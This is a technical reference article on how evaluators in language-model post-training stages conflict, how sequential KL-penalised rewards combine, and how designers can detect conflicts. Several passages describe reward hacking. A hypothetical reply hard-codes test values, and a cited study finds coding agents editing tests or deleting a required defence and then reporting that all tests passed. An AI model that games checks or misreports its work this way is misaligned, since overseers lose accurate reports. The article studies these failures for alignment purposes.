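# Conflicting evaluators across the training stages of a language model

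## Training stages and the evaluators that act in them

In pretraining, developers train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, decline dangerous requests or finish tasks. Developers train it to do these things in post-training, which runs in stages. Each stage has one objective and one set of prompts, and starts from the model that the previous stage produced.

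The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The evaluator is whatever supplies the training signal in a stage. It may be a person, a learned model of people's preferences, a program that checks answers, or another language model. A stage can succeed according to its own evaluator and still weaken or reverse what the model learned in an earlier stage. A pipeline has an evaluator inconsistency when two of its evaluators push the same behaviour in opposite directions.

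### The stages

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first. Developers gather examples of good responses, written by people or by another model, and train the policy to reproduce them. SFT doesn't use the policy's own responses, so it cannot penalize bad ones.

In preference training, the policy writes two or more responses to a prompt, and somebody picks the one they prefer. Some methods update the policy directly on these comparisons. The best known of these is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first uses preference judgements to train a reward model that can score any response. The policy then samples its own responses (rollouts), the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In *Q&A 3*, a set of lecture answers on post-training, Lambert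 says the push against below-average samples is the big difference from SFT.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps that loop but replaces the reward model with a verifier, usually a program that compares a final answer with a known one or runs code against a test suite. Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement against a program. In distillation, the evaluator is a teacher, a model whose outputs or token probabilities the student learns to match. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token.

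The reinforcement-learning stages often include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed earlier model, the reference policy. Training takes the log-probability that the current policy gives its own response, subtracts the log-probability that the reference policy gives it, multiplies the difference by a coefficient, β, and deducts the result from the reward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the SFT model as the reference to stop the policy from over-optimising the reward model. In RLVR, many developers drop the penalty because they reason that a verifiable reward leaves less to over-optimise. Lambert broadly agrees, though he notes that DeepSeek-R1 kept a KL term.

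*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now the common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. A response therefore counts as good only if it scores above the group's average. GRPO does not need a critic, a second network that is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). When every response in a group earns the same reward, the group provides no learning signal, which matters for conflicts between evaluators.

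### What each evaluator receives and where it errs

Human judges work from the prompt, the candidate responses and a set of instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses per prompt and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they could misread what a customer meant. Their instructions also changed from putting helpfulness to the user first during training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers really cared about. The same workforce therefore acted as two evaluators in the 2022 pipeline, and the two mildly disagreed.

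A reward model receives only text and returns a number, rewarding whatever features of that text predicted the labellers' choices. The InstructGPT reward models matched the preferences of labellers in their training set 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time, close to the rate at which people agree with each other. The main worry, more than average accuracy, is that reinforcement learning searches for responses that score well, including those that score well by mistake. Earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives it as the reason for not using learned reward models when training on reasoning tasks.

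Verifiers are harder to fool in some ways, but they still make errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors and finds that their direction depends on what the verifier tests. Programs that compare mathematical answers with a key are almost always right when they accept an answer, with a precision of at least 0.99, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers, often because of notation. On general science questions, they reject around half of correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) adds that such false rejections become more of a problem as the policy gets stronger. Test suites tend to make the opposite error and accept incorrect code. In one study that sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of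 the tasks. Language models acting as verifiers also tend to accept wrong answers, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Even a verifier that makes no such errors will give full marks to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning if it checks only the final answer.

A teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each token of the student's response. The student is rewarded for resembling the teacher, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the behavior it copies is good. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review of over 150 studies and system reports, lists what a teacher's written reasoning can pass on besides answers: ways of breaking up a problem, formatting, tool use, how it expresses uncertainty, and when it stops. If a designer picks a teacher for its mathematics, the student can also pick up how the teacher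 expresses uncertainty.

### From three steps to merged specialists

The 2022 pipeline consisted of supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and reinforcement learning against that reward model. All its judgements came from one group of contractors, who wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs, so there was little room for inconsistency.

In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace what happened next. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) already had two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe, ran SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR as a new final stage, in which a program scored the outputs of a policy already shaped by comparisons. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of the pipeline. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since extended) describes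 one stage of R1's training that used only rule-based rewards, followed by a round of SFT on selected outputs. The last reinforcement-learning stage then combined rule-based rewards with learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, so two kinds of evaluator acted within a single stage.

In 2026 several developers stopped training one policy directly on every reward. Lambert and Timbers explain that mixing mathematics, code and agentic tasks in one run eventually improves some capabilities at the expense of others, though their slides offer no measurements for this. These developers instead train a specialist for each domain, usually by SFT and then reinforcement learning, and merge the specialists into one student by on-policy distillation from several teachers. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) described this approach in January, with about six teachers. *DeepSeek-V4*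 (2026) describes more than ten, and a distillation stage that entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning of its predecessor. For tasks that have no simple check, DeepSeek also stopped using reward models that output only a score. The policy itself judges responses against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as answer, so policy and evaluator share one network.

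Not every model follows this pattern. Lambert and Timbers point to GLM-5, which keeps a sequence of reinforcement-learning stages, and to Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which merges its specialists by SFT on their written reasoning. Merging also doesn't eliminate disagreement, because someone still has to decide which teacher applies to which prompt.

### One request, three replies

Suppose a user provides a nearly finished pricing function and asks for a version that passes its tests. The specification calls for rounding half a cent up in one sentence and down in another, and the test suite includes a case based on each.

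Reply A praises the code, renames a variable and leaves one test failing. Reply B quotes the two sentences, says no consistent function can obey both, and stops. Reply C hard-codes the expected value for each tested price, so every test passes but the function is useless for any rule the user might have meant.

The case is plausible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a benchmark of similar cases, in which the tests contradict the task's written description, so any pass is proof of a shortcut. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that coding agents given such tasks rarely flag the conflict and instead edit the tests or hard-code the expected outputs. It shows one patch in which an agent deleted a security defence that the task required it to preserve, then reported that all tests passed. The paper also collects 22 conflicts of this kind that arose naturally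 in public code repositories.

Here is how four evaluators could rank the replies. The rankings are an illustration, not measurements.

| Evaluator | Possible ranking, best first | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| User's thumbs-up | A, C, B | The reply is pleasant and seems to move the work forward |
| Reward model trained for honesty | B, A, C | B discloses the problem; A flatters; C conceals |
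| Test-suite verifier | C, then A and B level | All tests pass, or they do not |
| Teacher with a warm, talkative style | A, B, C | Closeness to the teacher's own wording |

Each row depends on what the evaluator can see. A user who runs the tests before rating would probably move C to the top. The honesty reward model can put B first for the right reason only if it can tell a real contradiction from an invented one, which is hard. Biyani and Dvijotham gave a strong language model the codebase, the tests and tools to run them, and took the majority of five verdicts. The model still judged 39.8% of conflicted tasks to be sound, though it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of sound ones. A reward model that reads only the reply has less evidence, and may end up rewarding replies that report a contradiction whether or not one exists.

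The verifier gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0 and 1. GRPO converts these into advantages of about −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so it discourages the honest report (B) as much as the flattery (A). Without C in the group, all the rewards are zero and the verifier has no effect on B. The test suite therefore discourages honest reporting only if the policy sometimes produces the cheat (C).

The teacher gives a signal for each token, although the table suggests that it ranks whole replies. B could therefore gain on the sentence that points out the contradiction and lose on its curt opening.

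### Four situations

Several different things can go wrong between two evaluators, and they call for different remedies. The four-way classification that follows is this reference's own.

The clearest conflict occurs when two evaluators rank the same responses in opposite orders. The honesty reward model puts B above C and the test suite puts C above B, so training on one and then the other first encourages reports of contradictions and then discourages them. More data of either kind will not resolve this; somebody has to decide which ranking should hold. A verifier error creates the same kind of conflict if the policy can learn to trigger it, because the verifier then consistently ranks responses against the designer's intention. Gupta and Joshi report a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks in which a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

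The later evaluator may instead neither reward nor penalise the earlier behaviour. For example, two versions of reply C might differ only in a comment stating that the code fits only the tests. Both pass, so the reward does not favour keeping the comment. Training can still remove it, because every update changes parameters that many behaviours share. If the passing replies in a few groups happen to lack the comment, training also reinforces leaving it out. The earlier behaviour then drifts in a direction that is hard to predict. The loss of earlier learned behaviour in later training is called forgetting, whether or not the later evaluator penalises that behaviour.

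The reward model used by Ouyang and colleagues was probably indifferent to the skills their policy lost. The policy got worse at several reading-comprehension and translation benchmarks during RLHF, and mixing in updates on pretraining text greatly reduced the decline without lowering labellers' preference scores. If the reward model had penalized those skills, restoring them would likely have lowered the scores. Such drift is not inevitable. Lambert recalls from the work on Tülu 3 that RLVR changed models very selectively, so that they learned mathematics without getting worse elsewhere. The KL penalty limits this kind of drift, which is one reason to be cautious about dropping it.

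Random error in a single evaluator mostly slows learning. If a test suite sometimes times out regardless of the code it is running, for example, the policy cannot learn to cause the time-outs. The theory that Gupta and Joshi summarise predicts progress as long as the rates of false acceptance and false rejection add up to less than one. Results in practice roughly match this, with exceptions. A Qwen model whose rewards were wrong on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Averaging over more judgements helps against random error but not against opposed rankings, so a designer who mistakes opposed rankings for random error will pay for labels that cannot solve the problem.

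Finally, both rewards may be working as their designers intended, but at unequal strength. If reply B earns 0.3 for honesty and reply C earns 1 for passing the tests, C always has the higher total when the two rewards are added. Multiplying both rewards by ten changes nothing under GRPO, which divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so only their ratio matters. B scores higher once the honesty reward is worth more than the test reward. Designers set such ratios whether or not they think of them as value judgements. DeepSeek-R1 adds its accuracy and format rewards with equal weight, and MiMo-V2-Flash multiplies the outcome reward by a coefficient before adding it to the teacher's signal. When the rewards act in successive stages, nobody specifies a ratio, but the scale of each reward relative to its β has much the same effect, and under ideal conditions a short formula gives the result.

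## Calculating what a later reward does to an earlier one

### The optimum of one stage

The formula applies to a stage that maximises reward minus a KL penalty and trains until no further improvement is possible. Fix one prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, πref(y) for the probability under the reference policy, and r(y) for the reward. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that is zero when two policies agree and grows as they separate. The stage therefore maximises

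Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/πref(y)]

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual device for maximising under a constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β(log[π(y)/πref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

The multiplier λ is the same for every response, so log π(y) equals log πref(y) plus r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

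π*(y) = πref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales. For any two responses a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = πref(a)/πref(b) × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

Only the gap between the two rewards relative to β matters. Adding the same bonus to every response has no effect, and neither does doubling both the rewards and β.

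*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly β times the KL divergence of π from π*. This divergence is zero only when π and π* are the same, so no other policy does as well as π*.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to control theory. Todorov introduced control problems with KL costs in 2007, and Kappen had reached related results by another route in 2005. Ziebart derived a special case for reinforcement learning in 2010. According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the formula.

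For language models, the interpretation of the formula as Bayesian updating comes from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), which builds on Levine's 2018 control-as-inference framework. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. A small β makes the evidence strong. "Evidence" here means only what the evaluator rewards, so a flawed reward model updates the policy as strongly as a good one.

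### Two stages in a row

A posterior can serve as the prior for the next piece of evidence, and Bayesian updating gives the same answer whichever piece comes first. The same holds for training stages if each one takes the previous stage's model as its reference. Call the starting model π₀ and the models after the first and second stages π₁ and π₂. With ∝ meaning "equal after rescaling",

π₁ ∝ π₀ exp(r₁/β₁)

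π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r₂/β₂) ∝ π₀ exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂)

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives this sum for any number of stages that share one β. Using a different β at each stage changes only the weight of each term.

The two stages' rewards add, each divided by its own β. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, swapping the stages changes the intermediate model but not the final one.

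When the two evaluators disagree about a pair of responses, the final odds shift, relative to π₀, toward the response that scores higher in the stage with the larger reward gap divided by β. That response may still be the less likely of the two, because the final odds also depend on the starting odds. The later stage has no advantage from being later. If its evaluator's choice usually prevails in practice, the reasons are a smaller β, a larger gap, or one of the departures from the formula described below.

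The sum also applies when one reward is used repeatedly. Some developers periodically reset the reference to the current policy within a stage, and each reset adds another r/β. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows for diffusion models that the effective value of 1/β then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which can make the policy increasingly narrow and lead to reward hacking. Five rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.02. Comparing two stages by their β therefore requires knowing how often each one resets its reference.

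### A model that abstains or guesses

Suppose a model is given a set of multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and has no idea which option is right in any of them. It cannot tell the questions apart, so it must treat them all alike. Before the two stages, it abstains 20% of the time and guesses 80% of the time, so its odds of abstaining are 1 to 4, or 0.25.

In stage 1, an honesty evaluator gives abstention a reward of 1 and a guess a reward of 0, with β = 0.5. The difference in reward divided by β is 2, so the stage multiplies the odds of abstaining by e², about 7.39. The new odds are 1.85, so the model abstains about 65% of the time.

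Stage 2 has a verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstention. Guesses are right a quarter of the time, so guessing earns 0.25 more on average than abstaining. With β = 0.1, this gap divided by β is 2.5, so the stage divides the odds of abstaining by e^2.5, about 12.2, which lowers them to 0.15. The model now abstains about 13% of the time, less often than before it was trained to abstain.

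The formula uses the mean reward of 0.25, although the reward on any one question is 0 or 1, because the objective is an average over questions and a policy that cannot tell them apart can only respond to the average. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) treats the equivalent case of a choice with a noisy payoff, and its closed form also contains the mean reward. If the model could recognise each question, the formula would apply to each one separately, and stage 2 would multiply the odds of the right option against abstention by e¹⁰, about 22,000. The model would then be memorising the answers, which is a real possibility when a stage repeats a small set of questions many times.

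The verifier's average gap is only a quarter of the honesty evaluator's, but the verifier has the larger effect because its β is five times smaller. A single stage with β = 0.1 would have the same optimum if it gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for an abstention. A guess would then earn 0.25 on average, slightly more than an abstention. The settings of the two stages therefore imply that an abstention is worth a fifth of a correct answer, although nobody running them wrote that down.

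The result depends heavily on those settings. With β = 0.125 in stage 2, the two stages cancel out and abstention returns to 20%. With β = 0.25, it ends at about 40%. The model also ends up less honest when its guesses are more accurate. With the original β of 0.1, abstention ends at about 40% if guesses are right 10% of the time, but at about 1% if they are right half the time.

Reversing the stages confirms that order doesn't matter here. The verifier first lowers abstention from 20% to 2%, and the honesty evaluator then raises it to 13%.

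### Three choices of reference policy

The calculation so far assumed that stage 2 measures its penalty from the model stage 1 produced. Designers can instead keep the original model as the reference, or drop the penalty. The table gives the abstention rate at the optimum for each choice. In the last column, the verifier stage comes first, with its own β, and the choice of reference applies to the honesty stage that follows.

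| Reference in the second stage | Honesty, then verifier | Verifier, then honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The previous stage's model | 13% | 13% |
| The original model | 2% | 65% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

When stage 2 uses the original model as its reference, its optimum is proportional to π₀ exp(r₂/β₂), which does not include the first reward. Stage 1 determines where stage 2 starts but does not affect its optimum. In Bayesian terms, the designer has returned to the original prior and discarded the first piece of evidence.

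The penalty itself helps to undo stage 1 in this case. If the second evaluator were indifferent between abstaining and guessing, the optimum would be π₀, and training would lower abstention from 65% back to 20% even though no reward discouraged it. A designer might well keep the original model as the reference to protect earlier behaviour, but this protects only what the original model did on the prompts in the stage and works against everything the policy has learned since.

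A compromise is to penalise distance from several models at once. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives an exact solution for a weighted sum of such penalties. For this form of the penalty, the solution replaces the single reference with a weighted geometric average of the reference policies. If stage 2 splits its penalty equally between the original model and the stage 1 model, the honesty reward counts at half strength and abstention ends at about 5%.

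Korbak and colleagues point out that, with no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among those that tie. A guess earns 0.25 on average and an abstention earns nothing, so the probability of abstaining falls to zero, however strongly stage 1 encouraged it. The size of the gap affects only how long this takes, so an average reward of 0.01 for guessing would have the same result at convergence.

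The effects of stage 1 can survive here only in how the model chooses among responses that tie for the top reward. Suppose the model does know some answers, and stage 1 also taught it to state its confidence. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a correct response the same reward with or without that statement. Any split between the two versions is therefore optimal, and the split that training reaches depends on the starting model and the path training takes. Responses that tie below the top reward, such as two wrong answers that both earn zero, all disappear.

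Many developers do drop the penalty in RLVR, but real runs stop before convergence, which changes the prediction a good deal.

### Where order matters again

**Training stops early.** An unpenalised stage that stops early can end up close to a penalised one. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set KL distance. In the example, the match is exact because there are only two possible responses. If a developer runs stage 2 without a penalty and stops it when abstention reaches 13%, the policy is the same one that β = 0.1 would have produced with the previous model as reference. An unpenalised stage therefore doesn't have to end at 0% abstention, but its final rate depends on when the developer stops the run.

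Stopping rules can also make the order of the stages matter again. Suppose each stage runs until its policy reaches a KL divergence of 0.2 from the model it started with. If the honesty stage comes first, abstention rises from 20% to 48% and then falls to 18%. If the verifier stage comes first, abstention falls to about 0.5% and recovers only to 9.5%. Final abstention is nearly twice as high with honesty first, even though both orders use the same rewards and stopping rule, because a fixed KL divergence corresponds to a different change in the odds of abstention depending on where the policy starts.

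Theory is of limited help with unfinished stages. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves a guarantee for repeated reference updates in which each round only approximately reaches its optimum. But the guarantee covers a mixture that picks a round at random and answers with its policy, while developers normally release the last round's model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the Bayesian account. It does not explain why reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training in the 2022 RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues.

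There is also direct evidence that the result of training depends on the path taken, not only on the optimum. If only the optimum mattered, a developer could replace reference resets with a smaller β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise text and used a stronger reward model to judge true quality. No value of β matched the resets. The model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets, against 62.2% with a fixed reference. The researchers argue that resets guide training towards regions where small changes to the parameters matter less and the reward model is more accurate. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not show the same advantage, scoring 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.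 Still, the Pythia result suggests that the formula does not fully describe training.

**The algorithm changes the reward.** GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the r in the formula should be the rescaled reward, not the one the designer wrote. When a fifth of responses abstain and abstention earns 1, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the effective reward gap is 2.5 instead of 1. At 50% abstention, the gap is 2. The gap changes as the policy changes, and stage 1 in the example would have a considerably stronger effect than the calculation assumed. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which is closer to the formula because it omits this normalisation. Comparing values of β between the two algorithms would be misleading.

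**Responses become too rare to sample.** The formula works for small probabilities as well as large ones, but reinforcement learning can only reward a response that the policy writes. If the policy abstains 20% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has an 83% chance of containing at least one abstention. At 2%, the chance is only 15%. The remaining groups contain only guesses, so GRPO can't learn from an honesty reward in them. An honesty stage that follows the verifier therefore starts with far fewer groups it can learn from, even where the formula predicts the same final policy.

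*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a method that samples responses once from the reference policy, weights them by reward, and then trains on the fixed set. If the reference produces a correct response with probability p, the method needs on the order of 1/p samples for the target to put most of its weight on correct responses. More passes over the same data do not help, because they add no new responses. Sampling afresh from the policy as it improves does help, unless the probability is effectively zero. An unpenalised stage can push it that low. If the probability of abstention falls to one in a million, a later stage whose evaluator prefers abstention will probably never sample one.

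**The stages use different prompts.** The derivation began by fixing one prompt, a step that matters more than it seems to. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) spells out this step. The objective averages separate problems, one for each prompt, and the best policy solves each on its own. In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the same closed form to show that reinforcement learning can undo some of an earlier SFT stage, but they have to assume that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution.

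Most pipelines do not meet that assumption. An honesty stage may use obscure factual questions while the verifier stage uses mathematics and code. Taken literally, the formula then predicts no conflict, because the second reward never applies to the obscure questions and abstention on them stays at 65%. This prediction assumes that training on one prompt does not change behavior on another, as if the policy were a lookup table with a separate row for every prompt.

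**Learning generalises between prompts.** A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one question changes its behaviour on others. Training on a sample of tasks relies on this, but it also means that two evaluators can affect the same behaviour even when they score different prompts.

The effect occurs even with a single reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a program checking the answers and no penalty, and tracked its accuracy on test questions grouped by initial difficulty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group, but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest group and from 76.2% to 73.9% on a group of fairly easy questions. The formula treats each prompt as a separate problem, where a reward for correct answers can only raise the probability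 of a correct answer, so it cannot produce these declines. The differences are small and come from one model, but they are consistent with prompts competing for shared parameters.

The study of visual hallucinations that derived the sum of rewards also provides evidence against relying on it. Its three stages used preference pairs of increasing difficulty, and each stage used the previous model as its reference. The training objective extended DPO with terms that compare images as well as responses. If the rewards simply added up, the order of the stages would make no difference. With the easy pairs first, a 7-billion-parameter model finished with 7.0% of its image descriptions mentioning objects that were not there. With the hard pairs first, the rate rose from stage to stage, from 10.0% to 12.3%. Since the stages used different data, and probably none of them reached its optimum, the experiment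 doesn't show how much of the difference came from generalisation and how much from early stopping.

Training the model that abstains or guesses on a stage of solvable mathematics problems might teach it only to solve mathematics problems. It might also teach the model that answering always earns more reward than declining, and the model could then guess at questions it has no way of answering, although the stage contained none of them. The values of r₁, r₂ and the two βs do not determine which outcome occurs.

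## Comparing the evaluators before training and testing every goal after each stage

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a designer can't work out from the rewards alone how far one stage will undo another. Comparing the evaluators directly before training exposes many of the conflicts, and testing every earlier goal after each stage shows how much damage the remaining conflicts did.

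### Scoring the same responses with every evaluator

Before each stage, the designer samples several responses to each prompt from the model about to enter it and scores all of them with every evaluator in the pipeline. For a teacher, the score can be the average log-probability it gives the response's tokens. The designer then counts how often two evaluators rank a pair of responses to the same prompt in the same order. The responses should come from the model about to be trained, because a disagreement about responses it never generates can't affect reinforcement learning.

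Ties need a separate count. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 scores two wrong answers equally, which is indifference, not agreement.

Two unrelated evaluators agree on about half the pairs of responses by chance. A rate near 50% therefore suggests that they reward different qualities, and a rate well below 50% suggests that they reward opposing qualities. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports both cases. For each pair of goals, researchers scored an SFT model's responses with two reward models. In dialogue, the reward models systematically disagreed, so improving performance on one goal usually reduced performance on the other. In summarisation, agreement was close to 50%.

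A single overall rate can mislead badly. Suppose a designer compares a reward model for honesty with one for general helpfulness and gets these invented figures:

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Pairs in the same order | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 900 | 828 | 92% |
| Unanswerable questions | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| All | 1,000 | 836 | 83.6% |

The two reward models disagree on nearly every unanswerable question, even though their total agreement is well above the 72.6% among the InstructGPT contractors. If those questions made up 1% of the pairs instead of 10%, the total would be 91.2% and the conflict would barely affect it.

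The row for unanswerable questions doesn't need many examples. Unrelated evaluators would agree on at most one of ten independent pairs only about 1% of the time, so ten pairs can be enough to reveal a reversal this strong. Choosing which types to test is harder. A sensible list starts with the behaviors that earlier stages taught: abstaining, refusing, correcting a false premise, and reporting a contradiction in a specification.

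Broad types can hide conflicts too. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares answers from a model with separate output heads for helpfulness and honesty. When a user asks how to scan files for credit card numbers, the honesty head's answer avoids a faulty install command and doesn't print the card numbers on screen, so it is arguably more helpful as well. When a user asks what Real Madrid's president thinks about Ronaldo's contract, the helpfulness head's answer speculates about Ronaldo's future, while the honesty head's answer keeps to the source passage. A row labelled "factual questions" would average these two cases and hide the conflict in the second.

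Agreement rates also don't measure how strongly each evaluator prefers one reply to another. A stage's optimum depends on the reward gap divided by β, so the table should record each evaluator's average gap as well as which reply it prefers. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives an example with two replies to a request for help with a phishing website. The reply that refuses but offers legitimate guidance scores 16.87 higher for helpfulness than a flat refusal, and 6.19 lower for harmlessness. A designer still has to decide whether the gain in helpfulness justifies the loss in harmlessness, since scores from two reward models may not share a unit.

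The table can also go out of date. *GD²PO* (2026) tracked how often rewards conflicted during reinforcement learning. For some models, conflicts were common early in training but quickly became rarer, while for others they lasted longer or peaked later. Conflicts between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout. The comparison is therefore worth repeating on new responses partway through a long stage.

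### Training only on pairs that satisfy every evaluator

One response to a conflict is to keep it out of the training data. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, define a test for this. A training pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The pair satisfies Reward Consistency if the preferred response scores higher on every goal j:

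r_j(x, y_w) > r_j(x, y_l) for all j

In HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, 60% of pairs fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness. In existing methods for training on several goals directly from preference pairs, each goal adds a gradient, a direction in which to move the parameters. The researchers prove that the second goal's gradient does not oppose the first's if and only if the pair is consistent. The proof covers one pair at a time, so it doesn't rule out harm that spreads from one prompt to another.

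To test the criterion, Xu and colleagues took a Llama 3 model they had already trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on different parts of UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. They used GPT-4o to measure how often the model's answers beat those of the original SFT model, and a safety classifier to assess its replies to harmful requests.

| Data used for helpfulness training | Harmless replies | Helpfulness win rate |
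|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| New consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Training only on consistent pairs preserved the model's harmlessness but lost most of the gain in helpfulness. The researchers suspect that the smaller dataset limited the gain. It could also explain some of the preserved harmlessness, because less training changes a model less.

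They solved this by building new pairs. For each prompt, they sampled eight more responses from the SFT model, scored all the candidates on both goals, discarded inconsistent pairs and kept the pair with the largest helpfulness gap. This recovered nearly all the helpfulness and lost only six points of harmlessness. The new preferred responses may have a drawback that neither measure detects. In the paper's example, the new answer to a question about getting the most out of GPT adds a reminder to respect ethical guidelines, and users might not welcome such reminders on ordinary questions.

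The criterion becomes very strict as the number of goals grows. If goals were unrelated, half of all response pairs would be consistent across two goals, but only one in 16,384 across fifteen. Real goals overlap, so more pairs are consistent, but *STAGE* (2026) still reports that strict filtering with fifteen goals left fewer than 2,000 training samples from 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each. Xu and colleagues suggest requiring consistency only among the goals most likely to conflict, or letting in 5% to 10% of inconsistent pairs.

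Filtering also removes the cases that most need a decision. In the invented table above, it would discard 92 of the 100 pairs on unanswerable questions, reducing their share of the data from 10% to about 1%. The model would then learn how to treat unanswerable questions mostly from examples of ordinary ones. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* makes the related objection that filtering removes conflicts that express a real trade-off, such as whether to give out a senator's home address, along with conflicts between two responses of the same kind.

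### Sending the sharpest disagreements to people

A designer can keep the conflicts and pay people to review them. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) select the cases where the reward model and the policy disagree most. They reason that a reward model can do little harm when it agrees with a competent policy. When the two disagree, the reward model may be correcting a real fault, or both models may lack the information needed to judge the case.

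Their conflict score follows from the formula for a stage's optimum, in which the log-probability of a response rises with its reward. For each prompt, the method samples N responses and standardises both quantities, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The score of a response is the absolute difference:

|standardised reward − standardised log-probability|

To score a whole prompt, the method compares the two rankings of its responses. It counts the pairs of responses in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D), and computes (C − D) / [N(N − 1)/2]. This ranking score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The method sends raters the prompts with a low ranking score and a high average conflict score, starting with the worst conflicts if the budget is limited. It then retrains the reward model on their judgements and uses that model to train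 the policy. The cycle can repeat.

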